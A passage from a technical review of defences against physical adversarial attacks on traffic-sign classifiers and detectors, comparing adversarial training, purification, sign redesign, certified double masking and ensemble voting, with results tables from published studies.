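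| Defence | Mixed signs, clean | Mixed signs, attacked | German signs, clean | German signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 4.6% | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| Retraining on simulated damage | 98.0% | 50.7% | 99.6% | 36.4% |
| Diffusion purification | 91.72% | 52.48% | 86.41% | 48.54% |
| DISCO purification | 95.69% | 39.07% | 89.96% | 47.93% |

Retraining clearly helped and did not reduce clean accuracy. The 1.5-point gain on clean mixed signs is about nine pictures, which could be chance, and there was no gain on the German signs.

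However, the reported accuracy under attack may be too high, because the search stops after at most 450 variations. Successful attacks on the original networks took an average of 167 variations on the mixed signs and 32 on the German ones. After retraining, the averages rose to 377 and 389. Since these are close to the limit, a longer search would probably find more successful attacks.

### Signs with real damage

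Irshad and colleagues also tested three classifiers on pictures of signs with real damage. The one with ordinary training labelled 90.1% correctly, compared with 93.4% for the one trained with standard corruptions, such as blur and fog, and 95.4% for the one trained with simulated damage.

Augmentation is well suited to real damage, which is not chosen to mislead, so a carmaker worried mainly about neglected signs could reasonably stop there. It would not be enough against sabotage, because models given the same kind of training still misread between half and two thirds of attacked signs.

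### Cleaning the picture first

Purification uses a second network to remove an attack from the picture before the classifier processes it. The diffusion method adds random noise to the picture, which masks fine patterns, and then uses a generative network to remove the noise. DISCO reconstructs a clean picture from local features, one small area at a time.

Both methods raised accuracy under attack about as much as retraining did, but they usually cost more on clean signs. Diffusion purification beat retraining by 12 points on attacked German signs and lost to it by 13 on clean ones. It would make fewer mistakes overall only if attackers damaged more than

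13.19 / (13.19 + 12.14) ≈ 52%

of all signs. On the mixed signs, the figure is 78%. Purification is also more work for the car's computer, because the second network has to process every sign.

Purification may also be less secure than these results suggest. If Irshad and colleagues searched for attacks against the classifier alone, an adaptive attack that included the purifier would probably lower the scores.

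Rust and cracks are hard for a general-purpose purifier to remove because they look like part of a normal photograph. A purifier built for one kind of change might do better. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) proposes one that fills in the parts of a sign affected by patches of light. Irshad and colleagues' translation network can also run in reverse, turning a damaged sign into a clean one. They show examples of restored signs, but it would be more useful to test whether a classifier recognises these better than the damaged ones.

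### Shadows and light

Three studies measured how adversarial training affects attacks that use shadows or light. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used triangular shadows, Hsiao and colleagues used reflected sunlight, and *SLAP* (2020) used a projector.

| Change | Signs | Pictures added in training | Misread before | Misread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | LISA | Random shadows | 98.3% | 59.1% |
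| Shadow | GTSRB | Random shadows | 90.5% | 74.4% |
| Reflected sunlight | LISA | Made by the attack | 73–82% | 12–21% |
| Reflected sunlight | GTSRB | Made by the attack | 61–65% | 17–18% |
| Projected light, dim surroundings | LISA | FGSM noise | 100% | 0.06% |
| Projected light, dim surroundings | GTSRB | FGSM noise | 99.96% | 20.2% |

The tests differed too much to conclude from the table that training works far better against light than against shadows, even though the results seem to show this.

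### Random shadows in training, the worst one in the test

Zhong and colleagues simulated a shadow by reducing the lightness of a triangle on the sign to 43% of its original value, the average in a collection of real shadow photographs. Their attack searched for the triangle position that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the correct answer. Running that search for every training picture would have taken too long, so they added a shadow of random position and darkness to each picture, with a new shadow each epoch.

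Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points on both sets of signs. The average number of classifier queries needed for a successful attack rose from 91 to 850 on LISA and from 127 to 465 on GTSRB. But the search still found a shadow that fooled the classifier for most signs.

*Adversarial Catoptric Light* (2022) reports a clearer example of the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, though with ImageNet photographs instead of signs. The researchers added 27 colours of light to each of 50,000 photographs and trained a network on the resulting 1.35 million pictures. The network labelled more than 90% of such pictures correctly, but an attack that searched for the most harmful light still fooled it 69.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% for an ordinary network. The light in the attack was slightly stronger than in training, which may explain some of the failures.

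Training on bad shadows can be faster than running the full attack. One option is to adapt the worst-of-ten search used for generated weather, trying ten shadows on each picture and training on the worst for that picture. By the rule of thumb used earlier for PGD training, the trials take 10 units of computation and the update takes 3, for a total of 4.3 times as much as ordinary training. A search with 850 queries per picture would take about 280 times as much as ordinary training.

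Results with reflected light suggest that random trials could find many of the harmful cases. In *RFLA* (2023), a random search for the position and shape of a patch of white light fooled six ImageNet networks 81.5% of the time on average, compared with 95.1% for a guided search. Zhong and colleagues did not try an intermediate method of this kind, so their results probably understate what training against shadows can achieve.

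### Reflected sunlight

Hsiao and colleagues simulated circles of light on daytime signs and retrained four classifiers, two for each set of signs, on samples their attack generated. The attack's success rate fell by 44 to 61 percentage points. JPEG compression, random resizing and a general-purpose purifier changed the rate by no more than six points, and raised it in about half the cases.

This is the most encouraging result for training on the same kind of change as the test. But a circle of light is relatively easy to defend against, because three numbers describe it (two for the position of its centre and one for its radius). Training samples can cover its possible variations more thoroughly than those of a triangular shadow, which needs six numbers for its corners.

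However, Hsiao and colleagues allowed only 120 queries per attack. They chose this limit because success on ordinary classifiers levelled off at around that point, but attacks on a retrained classifier may need more queries. Zhong and colleagues' successful attacks on their retrained LISA network took 850 queries on average, so a limit of 120 would have missed many of them. Hsiao and colleagues' comparison of defences also covers only daytime signs and gives no clean accuracy, and they do not say whether they generated new samples as the classifiers changed.

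### Projected light

In the projector tests, the researchers shone a computed pattern onto a real stop sign, filmed it from many distances and angles, and counted the frames in which the classifier failed to recognise the sign. They trained the defended classifiers with FGSM noise, which looks nothing like projected light. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.4 points on both LISA and GTSRB.

The near-perfect LISA result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers computed the patterns for the undefended networks and then showed the same videos to the retrained ones. *SLAP* acknowledges that the attacker did not adapt. Such patterns can fail just because the network is different. In dim light, patterns computed for the undefended LISA network fooled the undefended GTSRB network in only 6.8% of frames.

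A fairer comparison uses patterns computed for a third network, the GTSRB one. In dim light, these patterns fooled the ordinary LISA network in 51.4% of frames and the retrained one in none. This suggests that retraining helps against attackers who don't have the classifier they are targeting. But every video showed a stop sign, so a network that defaulted to "stop" when its confidence was low would also get a perfect score.

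The benefit on GTSRB was much smaller in brighter surroundings. At 300 lux, roughly the level of a lit office, adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate only from 56.5% to 48.2%. At 600 lux the surrounding light largely washed out the projection, and the attack succeeded in 12.8% of frames without the defence and 10.9% with it.

The comparison of defences by MohajerAnsari and colleagues also can't show how any of the methods would do against shadows designed to beat them, because they computed the shadows for one GTSRB network and tested them on others. Four ordinary networks still read between 57% and 71% of the shadowed signs correctly, while Zhong and colleagues' network read only 9.5% correctly when the attack targeted it directly. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' own method, which trains on clean pictures with the help of written descriptions of signs, raised accuracy under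 shadow by 3 to 13 points on GTSRB.

Changing the hardware may work better than retraining against some light attacks. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025) studies patches that reflect light back towards its source, such as a car's headlights. Its defence, a polarising filter on the camera and another on the light source, stopped at least 75% of attacks on stop signs and speed-limit signs.

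## What is gained by changing the signs or the decision rule as well?

The defences described so far change only the classifier's parameters. Road authorities could also change the signs, and carmakers could change how the software turns predictions into an answer. In simulations, redesigned symbols raised robust accuracy by 16 to 32 percentage points on top of adversarial training. Classifying a sign under many masks can prove that no single small sticker will change the answer, but the best result on German signs proves this for only 60% of them. Voting among ordinary networks raised accuracy less but avoided many of the most dangerous errors.

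### Choosing the signs and the classifier together

Shua and colleagues added the design of the signs to the min-max problem as a second thing to optimise:

min_(θ,A) E_((x,y)∼D(A)) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here A lists the design of every class of sign, and D(A) is the distribution of pictures that cameras would take of signs made to those designs. If A is fixed at the present designs, the formula reduces to ordinary adversarial training. The team let the search change only the symbol inside the sign and its colour, because the outer shape tells drivers whether a sign is a warning or a prohibition.

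The team could not manufacture and photograph new signs at every step, so they used the simulated pictures of seven European signs described earlier. They collected five alternative symbols per class from the internet. Taking one class at a time, they adversarially trained five classifiers on each alternative and kept the symbol with the highest average robust accuracy. This greedy search compares 35 options instead of all 78,125 combinations, but it can miss symbols that work well only together.

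For the colours, they used gradients:

1. Pick the next class and generate training pictures with the current colours.
2. Adversarially train the classifier on some of them.
3. Compute attacks on the pictures of the chosen class.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that symbol's colour, and move its red, green and blue values by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that lowers the loss.

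The last step treats the colour like another parameter of the network. For stickers, the search ran for 400 rounds, so each of the seven colours got about 57 updates and could move by at most 0.57 on any channel. The starting colours therefore matter. The team ran the search ten times and kept the result that did best on validation pictures.

### How much the redesign helped

The baseline is the same network, adversarially trained on the current signs. The attacks are AutoAttack at ε = 8 and the four-sticker attack described earlier.

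| Network | Attack | Clean, present signs | Clean, redesigned | Attacked, present signs | Attacked, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Noise | 87.84% | 93.47% | 49.25% | 74.43% |
| VGG | Noise | 87.98% | 93.34% | 48.55% | 73.88% |
| MobileNet | Noise | 77.29% | 89.33% | 28.09% | 60.58% |
| ResNet-18 | Stickers | 95.81% | 97.11% | 67.53% | 83.86% |
| MobileNet | Stickers | 92.50% | 95.58% | 45.28% | 69.86% |

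The headline gain of 25.18 points is for ResNet-18 under pixel noise. The same network gained 16.33 points against stickers. Clean accuracy also rose in every case, though adversarial training usually lowers it.

Choosing the best of ten runs may make the method look slightly better than it is. But new classifiers trained from scratch on the final sticker design had robust accuracy within 1.66 points of the original result, so the gain does not depend on one particular network.

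Most of the improvement came from colour, but making the colours different was not enough. Random colours and a set of seven widely separated colours both did worse than new symbols in the usual colours.

The gain would probably be smaller for a full set of signs. The search tended to push colours towards those with every channel fully on or off. There are only seven such colours besides white, which is enough for seven classes but not for the 43 in GTSRB. Signs with different outer shapes could share a colour, but many speed limits and prohibitions have the same shape.

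The search also produced one design for noise and another for stickers, but a real sign can have only one.

### Can people still read the new signs?

Shua and colleagues showed each participant in an online study 14 pictures of signs, with seven possible answers for each. After excluding ten people with unusually low scores, they had 108 participants. Average accuracy was 94% for the current signs, 93% for the sticker-resistant design and 90% for the noise-resistant one. The one-point drop for the sticker-resistant design could easily be chance (p = 0.11). The four-point drop for the noise-resistant design was statistically significant, with errors rising from about 6% to 10%.

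The participants had seen a legend explaining the signs and were not driving. The study is good evidence that people can tell the new symbols apart, but it does not measure how quickly a driver would recognise one at a distance or at night. Colour-blind drivers need a separate test, which the team suggests for future work.

### Treaty rules and the cost of replacement

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, which most European countries follow, lets a country modify a symbol if its essential characteristics stay the same. New drawings of a bicycle or a lorry might therefore be acceptable. But the convention generally requires black or dark blue symbols on warning and prohibitory signs, so the colour changes, which gave most of the benefit, would probably need an amendment.

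Replacing signs would also cost far more than retraining. Adversarial training against stickers took Shua and colleagues about eight hours on one graphics card, and the search for a new design took about 23. If a country has ten million signs and replacing one costs €200, replacing them all would cost €2 billion. Authorities could save most of this by introducing the new design only as old signs wear out, but then both designs would be on the roads for many years, and an attacker could choose an old one.

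Redesigning signs is not worthwhile if protection against rare attacks is the only benefit. It makes more sense when a country is already planning new signs. Shua and colleagues say their method is not ready for use on roads and suggest licence plates as an application with fewer economic and political constraints.

### Austrian and German pictograms

Countries already draw the same signs differently, so comparing their designs gives some evidence about how design affects a classifier. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß, 2021) compares the current Austrian designs, a proposed new Austrian set and the German ones. The researchers generated 756,000 pictures of 24 classes, with the same backgrounds, blur and rain for all three designs, and trained 108 networks.

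| Trained on | Tested on current Austrian | Tested on new Austrian | Tested on German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | 98.89% | 80.18% | 83.94% |
| New Austrian | Not tested | 98.68% | 75.33% |
| German | 82.03% | 77.35% | 98.85% |

Networks trained on the design they were tested on showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the three sets. This is consistent with the gains from redesign, because these tests had no attacker and accuracy was close to 99%. The artists had also designed the new Austrian symbols for people, without trying to make a classifier robust.

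Design details did affect particular signs. The current Austrian pedestrian-crossing sign shows the stripes as thin patches, which vanish in degraded pictures. Networks trained on the current set misread it as a cyclist crossing 1.87% of the time, compared with 0.27% for the new design, which has bolder stripes. The new set caused other errors, such as reading "no motorcycles" as "no mopeds".

Accuracy fell by about 15 to 23 percentage points when the network was tested on a design it had not been trained on. A few signs caused much of the loss. For example, the German-trained network recognised only 1.13% of the current Austrian signs that prohibit lorries with trailers. Any new standard would therefore make older cars less reliable until their software was updated, even if people found the new signs clear. Maletzky and colleagues recommend training on several designs, with synthetic pictures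 of new signs until real ones are available.

### Proving that a sticker cannot change the answer

A carmaker can change the decision rule without changing any signs, and one such change gives a guarantee that adversarial training alone does not. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, whereas certified accuracy counts only the images that the classifier gets right and provably still gets right under every allowed change to the image.

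Such proofs are hard to obtain for pixel noise. Shua and colleagues ran a leading verification program on their noise-trained ResNet-18, allowing up to ten minutes per picture, and it could not verify any of them. Proofs are easier for stickers because a sticker leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, so covering it removes its whole effect.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) turned this into double masking, a method that works with any image classifier. Saxena and colleagues applied it to GTSRB. For 32 × 32 pixel images and a 5 × 5 sticker, they used 36 masks of 9 × 9 pixels, spaced five pixels apart. Along each axis, a sticker starts at most four pixels after some mask does and ends within that mask's nine pixels, so at least one mask always covers the whole sticker.

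The software then classifies a sign as follows:

1. Black out the area under each mask in turn and classify the 36 resulting pictures.
2. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, find the most common answer. For each mask that gave a different answer, keep it in place and add every mask in the set as a second one.
4. If all the two-mask answers agree with that different answer, return it.
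5. If no different answer passes this test, return the most common one.

To certify a test picture, the researchers check the clean version under each of the 36 masks alone and each of the 630 pairs, 666 combinations in all. If the network labels them all correctly, no sticker of the stated size can change the final answer.

To prove this, suppose someone adds a sticker to a certified stop sign, and mask M covers it. The masked picture is then identical to the clean sign under M, so the network answers "stop". If all 36 answers agree, they must all be "stop". If some other mask gives "speed limit 80", adding M hides the sticker and changes the answer back to "stop", so "speed limit 80" fails the second test. If "stop" is the most common answer, the software returns it by default. If it is not, M's answer differs from the most common one, and M passes the second test because every pair of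 masks that includes M gives "stop".

The proof assumes nothing about the sticker's colours or position, or about how much the attacker knows, but it does assume a single sticker that fits under one mask. With two separate stickers, the same argument requires correct answers under every combination of up to four masks. This raises the number of checks from 666 to about 67,000, and four masks can hide nearly a third of the picture.

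Certification also requires the true label, which a car does not have. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the classifier's performance on a test set, and a car cannot use it to determine whether its reading of a particular sign is safe.

On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Earlier certified defences had clean accuracies of only about 55%.

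### Why training decides whether the certificate is useful

When Saxena and colleagues used double masking with ordinary classifiers, it certified only 1.7% of test pictures of signs with a small convolutional network and 4.8% with ResNet-50. The rates are low because a picture loses its certificate if the network gets even one of 666 checks wrong. If a network were right 99% of the time on each check and its errors were independent, it would pass all 666 only about 0.1% of the time. Real errors tend to fall on the same pictures, so the actual rates are somewhat higher.

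Most of the damage came from the four masks over the centre, which are used in 138 of the 666 checks. They hide the digits on speed-limit signs, and the small network got no certificate for any of the 651 such signs in the test.

The remedy was to train the classifier on masked pictures:

min_θ E_(x,y) E_((i,j)∼π) [ L(θ, x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ, y) ]

In this formula, each mask m is 0 in the blacked-out square and 1 elsewhere, and π is the rule for drawing a random pair of masks. Half the time, the software draws the first mask from the 16 nearest the centre. Otherwise, it draws both from the whole set. The formula has no inner maximum because the decision rule handles the attack, and the classifier only has to recognise partly covered signs. Training is therefore much simpler than with adversarial rectangles, because there is no attack to compute.

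Saxena and colleagues tested both kinds of training on the same 2,000 pictures.

| Network and training | Clean, no masking | Clean, double masking | Certified | Attacked, no masking | Attacked, double masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
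| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

Mask-aware training raised certified accuracy by more than 50 points and lowered clean accuracy under double masking by 0.6 points on the small network and 2.4 on ResNet-50. The team trained each version only once, but the gain is far too large to be chance. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already improved double masking on ordinary photographs by training on partly hidden pictures.

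The 85.7% overstates robustness because the attack placed each sticker at a random position and targeted the classifier without its masks. Rao and colleagues had reduced an ordinary sign classifier's accuracy to 1.2% with a stronger search for colours and positions and a somewhat larger patch. The defended ResNet-50's accuracy on these pictures against the worst possible sticker is between 60.0%, which the proof guarantees, and 85.7%. Without mask-aware training, the range is 4.8% to 74.6%, so the certificate would be of little use to an engineer.

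The average may also hide a serious weakness on speed limits. Of the 2,000 test pictures, 1,349 do not show speed limits, and ResNet-50 earned certificates on about 1,200, so it could have reached 60.0% without certifying a single speed limit. That extreme is unlikely, because Saxena and colleagues show that errors under the central masks fell sharply after mask-aware training, but they give no certified accuracy for speed limits alone. If two masks cover every part of a digit that distinguishes it from other digits, no training can enable the model to identify it.

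### Fewer checks or more informative signs

Double masking takes at least 36 classifications per sign instead of one, and up to 666 when the answers disagree. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes the number of masks as a computational budget. Smaller masks hide less of the sign but must be placed closer together. For a 5 × 5 sticker, masks of 6 × 6 pixels would need a spacing of two pixels, which means 196 masks and more than 19,000 combinations to certify.

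Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, propose a single round of masking instead, with the masks arranged so that exactly k of them cover any possible patch. If the answers disagree and one class appears exactly k times, the software returns that class. The number of classifications grows in proportion to the number of masks. Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than double masking on ordinary image sets, but they did not test signs. The guarantee may also not hold, because an attacker can influence the answers under all the masks that miss the patch, and might make a wrong class appear exactly k times too. Double masking uses its second round to rule out such false answers.

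Yang's method addresses the problem of the hidden centre by replacing the sign's plain background with a grid of coloured squares. It chooses the colours together with the classifier, so that any small part of the sign identifies its class. With only 20% of the sign visible, the classifier identified 65% of ordinary LISA signs and 99% of those with a 3 × 3 grid. On GTSRB, the grid raised accuracy from 71% to 98%.

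The new backgrounds also helped when a patch covered 30% of the picture. Using a vote over small visible areas, the classifier was right on 63% of ordinary LISA signs and 95% of redesigned ones. These figures were measured against particular attacks and are not certified. Yang's main experiments also did not test how well people read the coloured signs, and the treaty and cost problems would be at least as great as for new symbols.

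### Voting among several networks

Another way to change the decision rule is to combine several classifiers. Gao and colleagues let their three GTSRB networks vote and gave more influence to those whose mistakes were less dangerous. They scored every possible confusion between two signs as 0, 1 or 10. Reading a 30 limit as 80 scores 10, while reading a pedestrian crossing as a school crossing scores 0. A network's risk is

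R = Σᵢ Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ

where Sᵢⱼ is the score for reading class i as class j, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of all test signs on which the network makes that error. Each network's weight in the vote is proportional to 1/R. The safest network, EfficientNetB0, received a weight of 0.573, compared with 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet. The software multiplies each network's class probabilities by its weight, adds them up and returns the class with the highest total.

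The table shows results on half of the GTSRB test set, about 6,300 pictures. Dangerous errors are those that score 10, and the attacks used ε = 0.03.

| Classifier | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | Dangerous errors, clean | Dangerous errors, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 92.95% | 46.90% | 33 | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.34% | 96.50% | 56.77% | 20 | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 97.32% | 55.47% | 16 | 118 |
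| Majority vote | 97.89% | 97.66% | 61.74% | 16 | 338 |
| Equal weights | 98.34% | 98.07% | 61.85% | 15 | 66 |
| Safety weights | 98.35% | 98.15% | 62.20% | 14 | 48 |

Under PGD, the safety-weighted vote was only 5.4 points more accurate than the best single network, but it made 59% fewer dangerous errors than the safest single network. Most of this reduction came from adding up the networks' probabilities, since doing so with equal weights already cut dangerous errors to 66. The majority vote did badly on dangerous errors partly because the software used AlexNet's answer whenever all three networks disagreed.

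The severity scores are debatable. They give 0 to a stop sign read as "go right" or as a general danger warning, although the car may fail to stop in either case. The safety weights also affect only how much each network counts, so the software still returns the most probable class, even when a slightly less probable one would be much safer to act on.

### Can one attack fool every member?

An attack can still fool a combination of networks if they rely on similar evidence. The three-pixel classifier with weights (1, −2, 0.5) gave the stop sign (0.6, 0.3, 0.6) a score of 0.3, and an attacker with ε = 0.1 could lower that score by 0.35 and change the answer. A second classifier with weights (1.25, 1, −1.25) gives the same sign the same score and is just as easy to fool. But the best attacks on the two classifiers partly cancel each other, so averaging the classifiers helps. The average has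 weights (1.125, −0.5, −0.375), and the attacker can lower its score by only 0.2, which leaves the answer as "stop".

If the second classifier had weights (0.5, −2, 1) instead, all its signs would match the first one's. The attacker could then lower the average by the full 0.35 and fool both classifiers with the same change.

Real networks fall between these cases. In the projector experiments described earlier, patterns computed for one sign network fooled a second in about half the frames, but patterns computed for the second rarely fooled the first. Gao and colleagues do not state which network they used to compute the attacked pictures, and they report no attack on the vote as a whole. Such an attack would be straightforward, because a weighted sum of probabilities has a gradient, just as a single network does. PGD would need three gradient computations per step instead of one. The 62.20%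 is therefore best read as an upper limit on the vote's robustness.

Even that figure is well below the roughly 87% that M. Singh and colleagues measured for a single adversarially trained network on GTSRB, under a longer attack of about the same size. Voting may still be worth adding to adversarially trained networks, particularly to reduce dangerous errors, but Gao and colleagues tested it only on ordinary networks. All the networks in such a vote also receive the same altered picture, whereas a stored map of speed limits does not depend on the camera.

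## Do the results hold for detectors and for cars on the road?

Adversarial training can also protect detectors, which have to find a sign before reading it. In the largest test, which used simulated patches on photographs of real signs, an adversarially trained detector failed on 3.8% of signs with a 10-inch patch, compared with 15.4% for the ordinary version. Larger patches still defeated some adversarially trained detectors. There is less evidence from production cars, because researchers can attack a finished car but cannot compare it with a version trained differently. They have found that stickers meant to hide a sign usually fail on these cars, but pictures designed to be mistaken for a sign worked almost every time on the two cars tested.

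### What a car adds to a classifier

A car's camera records the same sign many times. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 50 metres to a sign in 3.6 seconds, and a camera running at 20 frames per second takes 72 pictures in that time. The sign may be a few blurred pixels in the first pictures and large and seen at a steep angle in the last.

In each frame, the detector proposes many overlapping boxes, scores their contents and keeps the best. An attacker therefore has to spoil the reading in every box that covers the sign, and the boxes shift from one frame to the next. Tracking software then links the detections over time, usually bridging gaps of up to about three seconds. Some cars also store the sign's position or compare it with a map. The planning software or the driver then decides what to do. A classifier's robust accuracy measures only one step in this chain. In *Robust Vision Systems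 for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) argue for studying the whole chain and derive their list of threats from a model of the complete vision system.

### The dispute over detectors

Eykholt and colleagues cropped the signs by hand in their 2017 drive-by test, so the classifier always received a well-centred picture. Later that year, Jiajun Lu and others reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that the same stickered signs fooled neither of two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. A detector can't place its box very accurately, so the pattern reaches the classifying stage at varying sizes and offsets. Lu's team saw no evidence that any printed pattern could still work under all this variation and changes in light and angle.

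Two months later, three members of the team reported patterns that could fool a detector, Faster R-CNN (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and used 12 of the videos to compute patterns that lowered the detector's average score for "stop sign". All three patterns worked when software pasted them into video. When the researchers printed them and stuck them to a real sign, two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, a much more extreme pattern, worked better, though the researchers noted that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped.

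*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), by much of the team behind the original stickers, also reported that the earlier designs were not enough to fool a detector. The team then adapted its method to produce posters and stickers that made a detector miss a stop sign. Other stickers made it detect stop signs that did not exist.

*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence from drive-by tests. The attack was designed to make the Faster R-CNN detector report a chosen object, such as a person. It lowered the average loss for that label across all the detector's proposed boxes, over many simulated sizes and rotations. The researchers changed only the red part of the sign, so people could still read the white lettering. They then drove towards three printed signs from about 200 feet away, at 5 to 15 miles per hour, and ran the detector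 on every video frame.

| Intended reading | Frames | Read as a stop sign | Read as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Anything but a stop sign | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

The detector recognised an ordinary stop sign beside the printed one in every frame, so distance and lighting can't explain the failures. But this was a white-box attack, and it transferred unevenly to other detectors. Six of the seven others found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of the third design. The "person" design transferred better, and one of the seven detectors found a stop sign in only one of the 15 photographs of that design.

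Stickers designed for a classifier did not fool detectors, but attackers could exploit detectors' own weaknesses. Chen and colleagues thought it unclear whether adversarial training would help against such large, visible changes.

### Patches on photographs of real signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, tested this on 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. They left the photographs unchanged except for a simulated patch on each sign, which their software added as follows:

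1. Trace the sign's outline and find reference points on it, such as the corners of a rectangle.
2. Use these points to tilt and scale the patch to match the sign.
3. Compare the sign's pixel values with those of a standard drawing to estimate the light, and adjust the patch's contrast and brightness.
4. Blend the patch into the photograph.

If x is the photograph, p the patch and m the mask that marks its position, the result is

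x′ = g(m) ⊙ g(αp + β) + (1 − g(m)) ⊙ x

where g is the change of perspective, α sets the contrast and β the brightness. On a dim sign with α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, a white patch pixel drops from 1 to 0.5 and a black one rises from 0 to 0.1. The attacker's range of colours shrinks by more than half.

To check how realistic the simulated patches were, the team photographed 11 signs in four settings, with and without printed patches. The simulated patches differed from the real ones by about 0.11 on a 0 to 1 scale, or 28 out of 255. They imitated the real patches much better than unadjusted patches did, but the error is still more than three times the usual pixel-noise limit of 8 out of 255.

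The researchers tested the detectors Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO. The attacker knew the detector's parameters and designed one patch for each of 100 sign classes, using five photographs per class. For adversarial training, they computed a new patch for every training image with five steps of PGD and placed it at a random position. The table gives the share of signs that each detector missed or put in the wrong class.

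| Detector | No patch | 10 × 10 inches | 10 × 20 inches | Two of 10 × 20 inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 4.3% | 15.4% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 3.1% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| YOLOF, ordinary | 18.5% | 33.7% | 42.7% | 72.8% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 21.0% | 22.5% | 27.1% | 57.7% |
| DINO, ordinary | 14.1% | 32.0% | 35.4% | 62.8% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 9.4% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% |

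Small patches failed on most signs even without a defence, and adversarial training stopped nearly all the rest. The largest patches, which together would cover about 37% of a 36-inch stop sign, defeated the ordinary detectors on half to nearly three quarters of signs. Adversarial training helped Faster R-CNN greatly against these patches, but YOLOF still got more than half the signs wrong.

Adversarial training did little harm to performance on ordinary photographs. Mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding, locating and classifying signs, rose slightly for Faster R-CNN and YOLOF and by six points for DINO, though YOLOF missed slightly more signs. Hingun and colleagues mention a loss of about five points of precision in their conclusion, which does not match these figures and may refer to an earlier version of the test.

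DINO's results are suspiciously good, so the Faster R-CNN result is easier to trust. After training, DINO made more errors on clean signs (9.4%) than on signs with small patches (1.8%), which Hingun and colleagues suspect is a form of overfitting to the patches. The appendix to *REAP* describes a further test in which a patch covered the whole face of the sign, and the trained DINO still identified 22% of the signs correctly, out of 100 classes. Some signs have distinctive outlines, which may have helped, but DINO may also have learned to infer the class from the pattern of the patch, much as FGSM-trained networks can infer the label from the noise.

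### Why the detectors look better than the classifiers

An adversarially trained Faster R-CNN failed on 3.8% of patched signs, compared with 10% to 55% for the sticker-trained classifiers described earlier, but much of the difference probably comes from the test rather than from greater robustness.

Hingun and colleagues measured this on a simpler version of the benchmark, with 11 classes based on the signs' shape and size. They compared the real photographs with a kind of synthetic test common in earlier work, in which software pastes a drawing of a sign onto a random background. With a 10 × 10 inch patch, the attack succeeded on 43.9% of the synthetic signs that the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN had detected without the patch, but only 5.1% of the real ones. For the ordinary version, the figures were 73.1% and 39.2%. Lighting mattered most. Leaving out the lighting adjustment on real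 photographs raised the attack's success rate by 14 percentage points on the ordinary Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF.

The attacker also had to use the same patch on every sign of a class. When the researchers computed a new patch for each photograph, the success rate against the trained Faster R-CNN rose from 5.1% to 16.0%, even though they ran the attack for only 100 steps instead of 1,000. Rao and colleagues' attack on classifiers also computed a new patch for each photograph, and it searched for the most harmful position as well. As in the classifier tests, a real sticker falls between a patch shared by a whole class and a patch computed for a single photograph.

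The attack's success also varies with the size of the sign. A 10-inch square covers about 23% of the area of the smallest rectangular signs, 9% of the medium ones and 6% of the largest. Its success rates against the ordinary Faster R-CNN were 62%, 34% and 10%. An average over all signs can hide a serious weakness on small ones.

The detectors were also larger than most of the classifiers in the sticker studies, and they worked from photographs of 1,536 × 2,048 pixels instead of 32 × 32 crops. Nobody has separated the effect of these differences from the effect of the gentler attack. Hingun and colleagues ask for further research before anyone has full confidence in the result.

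*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences under 13 patch attacks and found that attacks designed around a specific defence could often bypass it. Tests with printed patches are still small. *AdROD* (2026) describes a robust detector that recovered some detections of a patched stop sign as a vehicle approached from 20 metres away, although one version took effect only after a delay.

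### Attacks on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently misled one car's commercial sign recogniser in real driving, even though the attackers had no access to its software. It was harder to tell whether such attacks work on cars in general.

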